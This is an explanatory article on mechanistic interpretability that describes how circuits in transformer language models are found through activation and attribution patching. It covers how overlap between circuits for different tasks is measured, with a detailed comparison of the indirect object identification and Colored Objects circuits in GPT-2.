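# Overlap and reuse of components among language model circuits for different tasks

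## What is a circuit, and why does it matter whether two tasks share one?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that can carry out one task more or less by itself. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. In a language model, the task might be choosing a plural verb after a plural noun, adding two numbers or naming the capital of a country. Researchers have described circuits for these and many other tasks, usually one task at a time. Whether circuits for different tasks share parts is a separate question, and the answer affects how much researchers can learn from a circuit.

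### The model as a graph

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Most work on circuits describes the next steps in terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each position in the text has a running total, the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

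The model's components, which do the reading and adding, are attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. Attention heads move information between positions. At each word, a head assigns most of its weight to a few earlier words and copies information from them. MLP blocks work on each position separately and consist of many simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work on circuits, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

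Because the stream is a sum, whatever a component adds stays in it unless a later component cancels it. A head in layer 2 can therefore affect a head in layer 9 directly. This makes the model a graph in which each component has a connection, or edge, to every component in later layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The number is high partly because each head has three separate inputs, which govern what it looks for, what it can find at each position, and what it copies.

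A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. The usual definition asks for the smallest subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on the task, meaning that one can spoil everything outside the subgraph and the model still does the task about as well as before. "Smallest" is more of an ambition than a tested property. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that researchers typically check only that a set of parts is enough, and make no claim that a smaller set would fail. Still, circuits are small: generally no more than 5% of the model, according to Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*

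### Finding the parts that matter

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to", a model should continue with "Matthew", since Robert is the giver. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They chose it because it is linguistically meaningful and can be solved by a procedure that people can follow, which is to pick the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

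The basic tool for this kind of tracing is activation patching, which uses two nearly identical prompts with different answers. The clean prompt is the one above. The corrupted prompt is "Matthew and Robert had fun. Matthew gave a ring to", where the answer becomes "Robert". To patch one head, researchers run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every component (its activation). They then run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace that head's output with the saved one. The rest of the run proceeds as normal, and they measure how far the prediction moves from "Robert" back towards "Matthew".

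TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a widely used software library, applies this method to eight prompts of the same type. On the clean prompts, the logit difference between the right name and the other name averages +3.55, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. On the corrupted prompts it averages −3.55, so the other name is favored by the same margin. A patch scores 0 if the difference stays at −3.55, 0.5 if it rises to 0, where the two names are equally likely, and 1 if it returns to +3.55. Patching each of the 144 heads in turn shows that only a handful, scattered between layers 3 and 11, have much effect. Apart from the first, the MLP blocks have little effect.

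Patching can also run in the other direction, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Corrupting one of them in the clean run changes nothing, because the other still works, so neither looks important. But restoring either one in the corrupted run brings back the right answer, which makes both look important. If the answer requires both heads, the results are reversed. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat patching from clean to corrupted as a test of what is sufficient for a behaviour, and patching from corrupted to clean as a test of what is necessary.

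Either way, patching detects only parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both of the prompts above are English sentences about two people, and both call for a name. The model must represent these facts somehow, but it does so in the same way on both prompts, so swapping those activations has no effect. In *How to think about activation patching*, Nanda describes a model as an enormous mass of circuits, many in use on any given input, and a close pair of prompts cancels out the ones that both prompts need. A corrupted prompt that differs more from the original cancels out fewer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend replacing all the names with unrelated ones to find every relevant component, and making narrower changes to find what information a particular component carries.

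A circuit is therefore specific to both a task and a contrast. This matters when comparing circuits, because two tasks may both depend on components for reading English that neither circuit contains. Their circuits will then look more separate than the computations are.

Ablation is a blunter method than patching. It switches a unit off, most simply by setting its activation to zero. But the unit may never output zero in normal use, and later components may rely on its usual output. Performance could therefore drop because the unusual value disrupts those components, even if the unit contributes nothing the task needs. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suspected this was why, so they replaced each activation with its average over similar prompts. Substituting the activation from a corrupted prompt, as in patching, stays even closer to what the model normally encounters.

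### Scoring every unit at once

Patching takes a separate run for every unit, which becomes expensive in large models. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed an estimate that covers all units with one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how sensitive a result is to each number inside the model. For each unit, the estimate is

effect of patching ≈ (new activation − old activation) × gradient,

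where the gradient is that sensitivity. For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version with 48 layers, Nanda put the saving at about 30,000-fold. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges. The weak point is that a gradient describes only very small changes. If the model's response is flat near the starting value and steep further along, the estimate comes out near zero for an edge that matters a great deal. EAP-IG, the method that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, reduces this problem by blending the two prompts in several proportions, usually five, and averaging the gradients. It is now the most common way to find circuits for large comparisons.

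To turn the scores into a circuit, Hanna and colleagues in 2025 took the edges with the largest absolute scores, since some parts of the model push against the right answer, and kept adding edges until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the full model's performance. They tested this by running the model on clean prompts while giving every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. Most of the model then carried information from the wrong sentence, so a right answer had to come from the circuit. The share of the full model's performance that the circuit recovers is called its faithfulness.

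Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, instead took a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring units on each prompt, then kept the units that recurred in a large enough share of the prompts, typically half. The percentage fixes the size of each single-prompt circuit, but the size of the task's circuit depends on how many units recur, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the task's circuit is faithful. Its overlap with another circuit is therefore not quite the same quantity as the overlap between two circuits that each reach 85% faithfulness.

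### How large a unit to count

Comparing circuits by their components can give a different result from comparing them by the edges between components. Two tasks might use the same ten heads but connect them differently, so their circuits would share every component but not every edge. Researchers can also compare circuits by single neurons, which are finer units than components or edges. The models in Li and Subramani's study, which have between 2 and 4 billion parameters, contain between 234 and 1,188 components but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Two circuits can therefore differ in many more ways when they are defined by neurons.

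Features are the most fine-grained units in common use. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents one concept, such as "this sentence is a question". Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Many neurons also share the residual stream. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model therefore have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, all able to write to it.

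As a result, one head in a circuit may do several unrelated jobs. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. They inspected by hand the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have multiple unrelated roles. This estimate depends on human judgement of what counts as unrelated, but individual cases can be very clear. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two parts of a year such as 1776 (which the model receives as "1" and "776"), links the pieces of long words, and helps measure the width of a line of text by attending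 from one line break to the previous one.

A task about dates and a task about line breaks could both depend on that head without sharing anything inside it. A shared component is therefore fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Shared features would be better evidence, but the autoencoder only approximates the model. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the output of an attention layer in GPT-2 small with the autoencoder's reconstruction, it preserved between 76% and 99% of what that output contributes to the model's predictions, depending on the layer. A circuit made of features may miss what the reconstruction leaves out.

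### One circuit per task, or one for everything

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe the worry that started much of the work on overlap. In what they call the most pessimistic case, a model handles every task differently. Researchers could then find a circuit for each task and be no better off than with the model itself. They would need a separate circuit for everything the model can do, and the work of finding the 26 heads for IOI would not help them with the next task.

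Complete sharing would be just as disappointing. Li and Subramani argue that if the same parts turn up whatever the task, finding them reveals little about how the model does any one task. Similarly, a spreadsheet program stops when the computer loses power, but the power supply doesn't explain how the program calculates. The usual tests for a circuit don't rule out such general-purpose parts. A set of them can pass the test for necessity because the task fails without it, and a large enough set can also pass the test for sufficiency.

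Researchers hope for something in between, with a moderate number of components that each do a recognisable job across tasks. They had already seen a hint of this in the IOI circuit. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, which lets a model continue a repeated passage. Elhage and colleagues identified them in very small models, and Wang and colleagues then found some in the IOI circuit, where they help by detecting that a name has occurred twice rather than by continuing a passage. The TransformerLens tutorial guesses that the model had these heads anyway and reused them for IOI.

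When tasks share components, each component that researchers understand helps explain the model's behaviour on many tasks. Sharing also makes a model riskier to change. Some editing methods alter particular weight matrices to change a single fact, and Li and Subramani warn that such an edit may disturb other behaviour if the same matrices support many tasks.

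## How is the overlap between two circuits measured?

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count the units they have in common. Large circuits share more units than small ones just by being large, so researchers usually divide the count by the number of units in the two circuits together. The result is the intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index:

IoU = units in both circuits ÷ units in at least one of them.

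Identical circuits have an IoU of 1, and circuits with nothing in common have an IoU of 0.

Suppose a model's graph has 10,000 edges, which is realistic given that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,009 for Pythia-1b, an open model with a billion parameters. The circuit for one task has 100 edges, the circuit for another has 400, and they share 80. Together they cover 100 + 400 − 80 = 420 edges, so the IoU is 80/420, or 0.19. The larger circuit contains four fifths of the smaller one, but the IoU is low because the circuits differ so much in size. Even if the larger circuit contained all 100 edges of the smaller one, the IoU would be only 100/400, or 0.25. In general, the IoU cannot exceed the size of the smaller circuit divided by the size of the larger.

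Real circuits can differ in size by a factor of about four. Across the five models that Hanna and colleagues compared in 2025, the circuit for subject–verb agreement had 0.71% of the model's edges on average. The circuit for Colored Objects, where the model reads a list of objects and names the color of one, had 3.00%. Two circuits of these sizes can have an IoU of at most about 0.24, so a value of 0.2 would mean that the larger circuit contains almost nine tenths of the smaller. Between two circuits of equal size, 0.2 would mean that each contains only a third of the other.

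Recall avoids this ceiling by measuring one direction at a time. It is the share of one circuit's units that also belong to the other. In the example, the larger circuit has a recall of 80/100, or 0.8, on the smaller, and the smaller has a recall of 80/400, or 0.2, on the larger. But large circuits get high recall too easily. A circuit containing half the model would have a recall of about 0.5 on any other circuit, even one picked at random. In the 2025 comparison, recall seemed to depend mostly on the sizes of the circuits.

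### How much overlap would chance produce?

Two random circuits would also share a few edges. In the example, the larger circuit has 4% of the model's edges, so 100 edges drawn at random would include about four of them (100 × 400 ÷ 10,000). The hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the odds of drawing a certain number of hearts in a hand of cards, gives the probability of each possible overlap:

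P(k shared edges) = C(400, k) × C(9,600, 100 − k) ÷ C(10,000, 100),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues counted an overlap as significant if random circuits would share that many units less than 1% of the time. Here, ten shared edges would be enough, which is an IoU of just 0.02. The actual overlap of 80 edges is far beyond anything chance would produce.

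This test is very easy to pass. In the 2025 study, nearly every pair of circuits passed it, although the median IoU was only 0.11. The baseline treats every edge as equally likely to be in a circuit, but in real circuits some edges are much more likely to appear than others. All the circuits in that study contained every MLP block in the model, and the edges common to all of them mostly connected MLP blocks to each other. When circuits for every task share some components, any two of them will overlap more than random circuits would, whether or not the tasks have anything particular in common.

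A stricter baseline makes the random circuits resemble real ones. Sheng and Fu (2026) used one in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* to study two versions of a small model that predicts steps in logical proofs, one an ordinary network and the other with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections in each version and found an average IoU of 0.163. They then drew groups at random, favoring higher-scoring ones, and got 0.155, a difference well within chance.

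It also helps to know how much circuits for the same task overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits repeatedly for one copying task in Pythia-1.4b, and pairs of circuits for the same kind of input had an average IoU of only 0.385. By that standard, an IoU of 0.37 between two tasks would be close to the practical maximum.

### Running one task's circuit on another task

Instead of counting shared units, researchers can check whether one task's circuit is able to perform another task. This is cross-task faithfulness. The test is the same as for ordinary faithfulness, except that both the clean and the corrupted prompts come from the second task. Only the list of edges comes from the first. The score is

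faithfulness = (borrowed circuit − corrupted) ÷ (full model − corrupted),

where each term stands for performance on the second task, such as the average logit difference between the right and wrong answers.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0 on clean prompts and −1.0 on corrupted ones, and the borrowed circuit reaches 1.0. Its faithfulness is (1.0 + 1.0) ÷ (3.0 + 1.0), or 0.5, which means it closes half the gap between the corrupted run and the full model. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.5 might still favor the right answer on most prompts, because a logit difference of 1.0 makes the right answer about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one.

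Faithfulness scores can fall below 0 or above 1. A negative score means the circuit does worse than the corrupted run, and a score above 1 usually means the circuit leaves out components that make the right answer less likely. Scores also become unstable when the full model does only slightly better on clean prompts than on corrupted ones. If the gap were 0.2 instead of 4.0, a change of 0.1 in the circuit's performance would change its faithfulness by 0.5.

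Some studies divide the score again, by the faithfulness of the second task's own circuit. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) does this when comparing circuits of a fixed size. If the task's own circuit reaches 0.85, the 0.5 in the example becomes 0.59. This is reasonable, since a circuit from another task is unlikely to do better than the task's own, but it means that scores from different studies are not always on the same scale.

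### Why overlap and faithfulness can disagree

In the early 2020s, researchers often judged automatic circuit-finding methods by how much their circuits overlapped with ones found by hand. Hanna and colleagues argued against this in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. They took the smallest circuit from plain edge attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. On Greater-Than, where the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, the same test gave 51%. A single missing connection can make a circuit fail. On subject–verb agreement, plain attribution patching missed the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which was probably why its circuits performed badly.

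They then compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small, using the smallest circuit they had found for each task that was at least 85% faithful. Overlap and cross-task faithfulness correlated strongly overall, at 0.86 when they counted shared components and 0.83 for shared edges. But some of these cases were easy to predict, because circuits with almost nothing in common can rarely do each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits almost always can.

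For pairs of circuits with moderate overlap, it was harder to predict how well each circuit would do on the other's task. The Capital–Country task was to complete "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania", and the Hypernymy task was to complete "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". Their circuits had a component IoU of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital–Country, but the Capital–Country circuit reached only 0.2 on Hypernymy. IoU is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this difference. The circuits for two variants of Greater-Than, one about prices and one about number sequences, had a similar IoU of 0.64, and each did well on the other's task.

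The Hypernymy circuit was much larger than most of the others, which probably explains part of the asymmetry. Recall accounts for size, so Hanna and colleagues tried it in place of IoU. It reproduced some of the pattern but made Hypernymy look too similar to the Greater-Than tasks. It matters which units two circuits share, but IoU and recall both count an essential edge the same as one that barely made it into the circuit.

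Low overlap is also weak evidence that two tasks are independent. Kisako and colleagues point out that a small number of edges may account for much of the performance on several tasks, and a count of shared edges gives them little weight. In 2025, Hanna and colleagues defended cross-task faithfulness as a valid measure of similarity because it does reflect the importance of those edges. Across their ten tasks, it suggested a different grouping from IoU. However, one task's circuit can score well on another task by including parts that help with the second task and leaving out parts that work against it. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that the first circuit contains the whole mechanism for the second task.

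### Ablating another task's circuit

Cross-task faithfulness keeps a circuit and spoils the rest of the model. Li and Subramani did the opposite: they switched a circuit off and left the rest alone. They summarise the results with the specificity gap. For a given task,

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating its own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating each other task's circuit.

If ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 percentage points, and ablating the circuits for other tasks lowers it by 55 points on average, the gap is 5 points and most of the damage is not specific to addition. Using one method of finding circuits, Li and Subramani found an average gap of 0.7 points for circuits made of components and 29.4 points for circuits made of neurons.

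A gap near zero can mean either that every circuit is essential to the task or that none of them matters. Li and Subramani found an example of the second case, where ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Interpreting the gap therefore requires looking at the two losses it is calculated from.

The gap can also miss parts that are specific to a task. If all the circuits contain a component that the model cannot work without, ablating any circuit reduces accuracy to zero. The task's own circuit might also contain parts that only this task needs, but removing them cannot lower accuracy further. To check for this, Li and Subramani also split pairs of circuits into shared and exclusive parts and ablated each separately.

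The specificity gap does not correct for circuit size either, although removing more of a model usually does more damage. Li and Subramani did control for size when they tested whether a circuit matters at all. They compared it with a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same size and the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. The gap also depends on which other tasks are in the comparison. Two of their six tasks were the easy and hard halves of the same science exam, ARC, and including such similar tasks will tend to shrink the gap for both.

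### Measuring how far a single prompt uses a circuit

All of these measures apply to whole tasks, but a model may use a circuit on some prompts and not on others. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, measure this with an item's loading on a reference circuit. Their reference circuit was the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores on sums written in digits, such as "44 + 22 =". For the same sum written in words, they calculated a score for every neuron on that one prompt and added up the scores of the neurons in the reference circuit:

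loading = sum of the prompt's attribution scores over the reference circuit.

Attribution scores normally measure how much each neuron contributes to the correct answer. When the model gets most answers wrong, these scores highlight neurons that would have produced the right answer instead of those that produced the actual one. De Varda and colleagues therefore used the model's own answers, comparing its answer to each sum with its answer when the signs were reversed.

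Low loading was more informative than high loading. The model almost always got the answer wrong on prompts where it hardly used the reference circuit. It was more likely to be right when it used the circuit heavily, but it still often failed. The reference circuit also has to come from problems the model can solve, since circuits found on problems it got wrong did not predict success in other formats. Loading measures only how much a set of neurons contributes, so two prompts could have the same loading even if the neurons took part in different calculations.

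### Choices that change the result

Before making any of these comparisons, researchers have to decide how large the circuits should be. If they give every circuit the same share of the model's edges, unequal sizes no longer limit the IoU. But that share may add unnecessary edges to the circuit for a simple task and be too small to include all the edges a complex task requires. If they instead require every circuit to reach the same faithfulness, each circuit has roughly the edges its task requires, but the sizes differ again.

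Kisako and colleagues tried both approaches in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used the top 2.5% of edges, then the top 5%, then the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85. Arithmetic and language tasks stayed broadly separate with all three methods, but cross-task faithfulness fell with the third, especially for the circuits that convert expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3" into words or back. Kisako and colleagues think the fixed-size circuits for these simple tasks had included extra edges that happened to be useful for other tasks.

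Even the rule for breaking ties can greatly change the measured overlap. Sheng and Fu picked the ten highest-scoring attention heads out of 1,024 in each version of their model, and the two lists had an average IoU of 0.67, equivalent to eight shared heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the program chose among them in numerical order, which tends to select the same heads both times. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the IoU dropped to 0.03, or about one shared head in every two comparisons. They recommend that studies report the tie-breaking rule along with the type of graph, the cut-off and the random baseline.

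Granularity affects how much overlap to expect by chance. If two random circuits each contain a share p of the model's units, their expected IoU is about p ÷ (2 − p). In the 2025 study by Hanna and colleagues, circuits made of components contained around 25% of the model on average, which gives a chance IoU of about 0.14. For circuits with 2% of the edges, the chance IoU is about 0.01. An IoU of 0.15 would therefore be close to chance for these component circuits but far above chance for the edge circuits.

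Real overlap also depends on whether components or edges are compared. Hypernymy and Capital–Country shared many components, but their edge overlap was not unusual compared with other pairs. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which examines how models grade text, reports that the same components recur across data samples while the top edges vary. Some of the difference in edges between circuits may therefore come from sampling rather than from the tasks.

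The choice of units also affects the results when researchers test a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits of edges in two ways. The strict test preserved only the circuit's edges, while the lenient test preserved every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the lenient test. A circuit found for one task might therefore pass the lenient test on another task mainly because of edges that belong to neither task's circuit.

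Researchers also have to choose whether to rank units by signed or absolute scores. Signed scores select only units that push towards the right answer, which produces circuits that perform better. Absolute scores, which Hanna and colleagues prefer, also select units that push against it. Overlap is then harder to interpret, because an edge that helps with one task and interferes with another counts as shared.

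Finally, the kind of ablation determines what a circuit has to do on its own. Activations from corrupted prompts still carry whatever the original and corrupted prompts have in common, such as the sentence pattern, so a borrowed circuit can do well without the components that process this shared information. Setting activations outside the circuit to zero would remove it. Li and Subramani used zeros for the specificity gap. This risks unrelated damage to the model, but their conclusions also held when they used average activations.

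### Weighting units by their importance

A natural improvement would be to give important units more weight. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues suggested weighted graph edit distance, which adds up the differences between each edge's scores on the two tasks. It uses every edge in the model, so it needs no cut-off. They also tried cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the two tasks' scores, treated as vectors. In their pilot experiments for the 2025 study, however, both measures gave very similar results for all the circuits and didn't distinguish related tasks from unrelated ones.

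They think this happens because the scores are better at ordering the edges than at estimating the size of each effect. Small errors also add up over tens of thousands of edges. But the ordering may not be very reliable either. In the 2024 study, EAP-IG ranked the full set of edges less accurately than plain attribution patching, although it did better on the top 50 or so. Li and Subramani scored components on the same prompt with EAP-IG and another method, relevance patching, and found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two sets of scores. A weighted measure could therefore easily depend more on the scoring method than on the tasks.

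Weighted versions of IoU still use a cut-off, so they ignore the many unimportant edges. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026), which compares circuits for different patterns of reasoning, takes each edge's scores on two tasks and divides the sum of the lower scores by the sum of the higher ones. An edge that scores 0.9 on one task and 0.3 on the other adds 0.3 to the numerator and 0.9 to the denominator. The result depends on how accurate the scores are.

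*MINAR* (2026) avoids that problem by weighting each edge by the size of the corresponding weight in the network. It studies a network trained to run graph algorithms, not a language model, and finds substantial overlap between the circuits for three related algorithms, as expected. But an edge's weight is the same for every task, so this version of the measure cannot show that one task relies on a shared edge much more than another does.

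## Do indirect object identification and other tasks use the same attention heads?

Merullo and colleagues made the first detailed comparison of two language model circuits before researchers used most of these measures. They worked out what each attention head did in IOI and in Colored Objects, then counted the heads the two circuits shared. They could do this because Wang and colleagues had already described the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small head by head.

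### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the prediction, looking first for heads that directly changed the logits, then for heads that changed those heads, and so on towards the start of the model. In ordinary activation patching, a change to one head spreads through every later layer, so it is hard to tell whether the head affects the prediction directly or only through other heads. They therefore introduced path patching, which sends a head's changed output to only one chosen destination, such as the logits or a particular later head, while the other attention heads keep their original outputs.

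Run forwards, the circuit handles "Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to" in three steps:

1. At the second "Robert", the model detects the repetition. Three duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "Robert". Four induction heads get there indirectly: two previous-token heads have already copied information about the first "Robert" onto the word after it, and the induction heads attend to that word. Both groups record where the earlier "Robert" was.
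2. At the final word, "to", four inhibition heads put about half of their attention on the second "Robert" and pick up this record. They write a signal that steers later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Also at "to", three mover heads look back over the names and copy what they attend to into the prediction. Because of the inhibition signal, most of their attention goes to "Matthew" (59% on average).

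To check that the mover heads copy names, Wang and colleagues took each name's vector from early in the model and calculated what a mover head would output if it attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The signal from the first step is mostly about position. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with output from sentences that had a different position signal. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads did. Using sentences with a different name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. The signal therefore means something like "avoid this place in the text", which could work just as well for words that aren't names.

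These steps involve 16 of the 26 heads. Two more are negative mover heads, which lower the score of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these stop the model from being overconfident. The other eight are backup heads, which take over the copying when the mover heads fail. Knocking out all three mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

The 26 heads together recover 87% of the full model's logit difference, but the description is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for and found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart, which is most of the model's original logit difference. They also left the MLP blocks out of the circuit, although the model could not do the task when every MLP block after the first was removed. Overlap with this circuit therefore covers only attention heads, and two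 tasks could share all of these heads while the MLP blocks did quite different work for each.

### Colored Objects

GPT-2 small is poor at Colored Objects, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads (384 in total). They first repeated the IOI analysis and found the same kinds of heads, but the negative mover head behaved differently. In GPT-2 Medium, it attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's score, which helps the model answer correctly. It was the most important single head for the logit difference.

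A Colored Objects prompt begins with an example question and its answer. It might then list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's color. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colors, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among them.

The Colored Objects circuit starts and ends like the IOI circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before, and mover heads at the end of the prompt attend to the color words and copy one of them. In the middle, the circuit has three content-gatherer heads instead of inhibition heads. These attend from the final position to the question and collect information about which object it concerns. The repeated word therefore helps the mover heads find the right color, whereas in IOI it is the word they should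 avoid. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Blocking the same attention in three other heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

They then compared the most important 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. The two circuits shared 25 heads. IOI had four others (three inhibition heads and the negative mover) and Colored Objects had three (its content gatherers), for a total of 32. The study's well-known 78% figure is the intersection over union (IoU), 25/32. These numbers imply circuits of 29 and 28 heads. Two random sets of those sizes, drawn from 384 heads, would share about two heads and have an IoU of about 0.04.

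The overlap is clearly not due to chance, but it isn't typical of pairs of tasks. Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because they had studied it before and noticed that it seemed to need the same strategy as IOI, picking one item from a list of candidates. They also chose the 2% cut-off because it was the lowest one that included the relevant heads for both tasks. The shared heads also differ in importance between the two tasks. Head 15.14 (head 14 in layer 15, counting from zero) was the most important mover head for Colored Objects, while 18.5 mattered much more for IOI.

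### Repairing one circuit with knowledge of the other

Merullo and colleagues also examined the four heads specific to IOI in Colored Objects. The inhibition heads attended to color words, but they spread their attention over all three candidates and the answer to the example question, so they did not usefully guide the mover heads. Patching them improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. The negative mover put most of its attention on the first token, as heads often do when they aren't contributing to a task.

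If these heads worked with the mover heads as they do in IOI, making them attend to the wrong colors should improve the model's accuracy. Merullo and colleagues tested this by forcing each of the four heads to split its attention equally between the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no mistakes on prompts it had got right before the change. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the three inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover head.

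These figures are evidence of how the heads are connected. They don't measure how well the model could do unaided, since the researchers had to know which colors were wrong to set the attention. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative about the connections than the result for the negative mover, because the inhibition heads work mainly through the mover heads. One of them also affects the logits directly, but too weakly to explain the improvement. The negative mover lowers the score of anything it attends to, so pointing it at two of the three colors favors the third almost automatically.

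The mover heads responded as they would in IOI. Their attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right color held steady or rose, by 2.7% on average. Their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Among the heads that Merullo and colleagues had not altered, those that mattered most to the prediction beforehand also tended to gain the most (rank correlation 0.69).

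This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the count of 25 heads, since shared heads can do unrelated jobs. Here, results in the other task, including how later heads responded, matched predictions from the IOI circuit. This suggests that the inhibition and mover heads form a unit that works on colors as well as names.

However, the experiment also shows that GPT-2 Medium doesn't use this unit properly in Colored Objects without intervention. Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about which object matters may arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use, because the content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. Some errors have simpler causes. For example, mover head 19.15 attends too strongly to the word "brown" and often copies it when it is the wrong answer.

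Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, also used one task to make a prediction about another. They gave Pythia-410M strings of 200 symbols, with varying numbers of Bs and Cs, and looked for heads that made the model's preference between "yes" and "no" depend on those numbers. Neither answer was correct. In a second task, in ordinary language, the model was given sixteen reports, such as statements that an item was open or not closed, and had to answer whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating eight heads chosen using only the symbol task lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of eight heads from the same layers. Since they fixed the set of heads before testing it on the second task, they could not have tuned it to produce an overlap. But this is again a small model, with the same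 number of attention heads as GPT-2 Medium.

### Tasks that need a different strategy

For comparison, Merullo and colleagues traced two more circuits in GPT-2 Medium, one for Greater-Than, where the model completes a range of years, and one for World Capitals, with prompts such as "The capital of France is". They reported that the Greater-Than circuit shares 3 of its 18 components with IOI and 4 with Colored Objects, and that the World Capitals circuit shares 4 of its 16 components with both.

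These figures (17%, 22% and 25%) measure recall, so they aren't comparable with the IoU of 78% for IOI and Colored Objects. The Greater-Than and World Capitals circuits also include MLP blocks, which can't count as shared because the IOI and Colored Objects circuits exclude them by design. The table below uses the circuit sizes given above (29 and 28 heads) to compare the results on a common basis, with approximate IoU values.

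| First circuit | Second circuit | Components in both | Share of first circuit | Share of first circuit's heads | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | Colored Objects | 25 | 86% | 86% | 0.78 |
| Greater-Than | IOI | 3 | 17% | 33% | 0.07 |
| Greater-Than | Colored Objects | 4 | 22% | 44% | 0.10 |
| World Capitals | IOI | 4 | 25% | 57% | 0.10 |
| World Capitals | Colored Objects | 4 | 25% | 57% | 0.10 |

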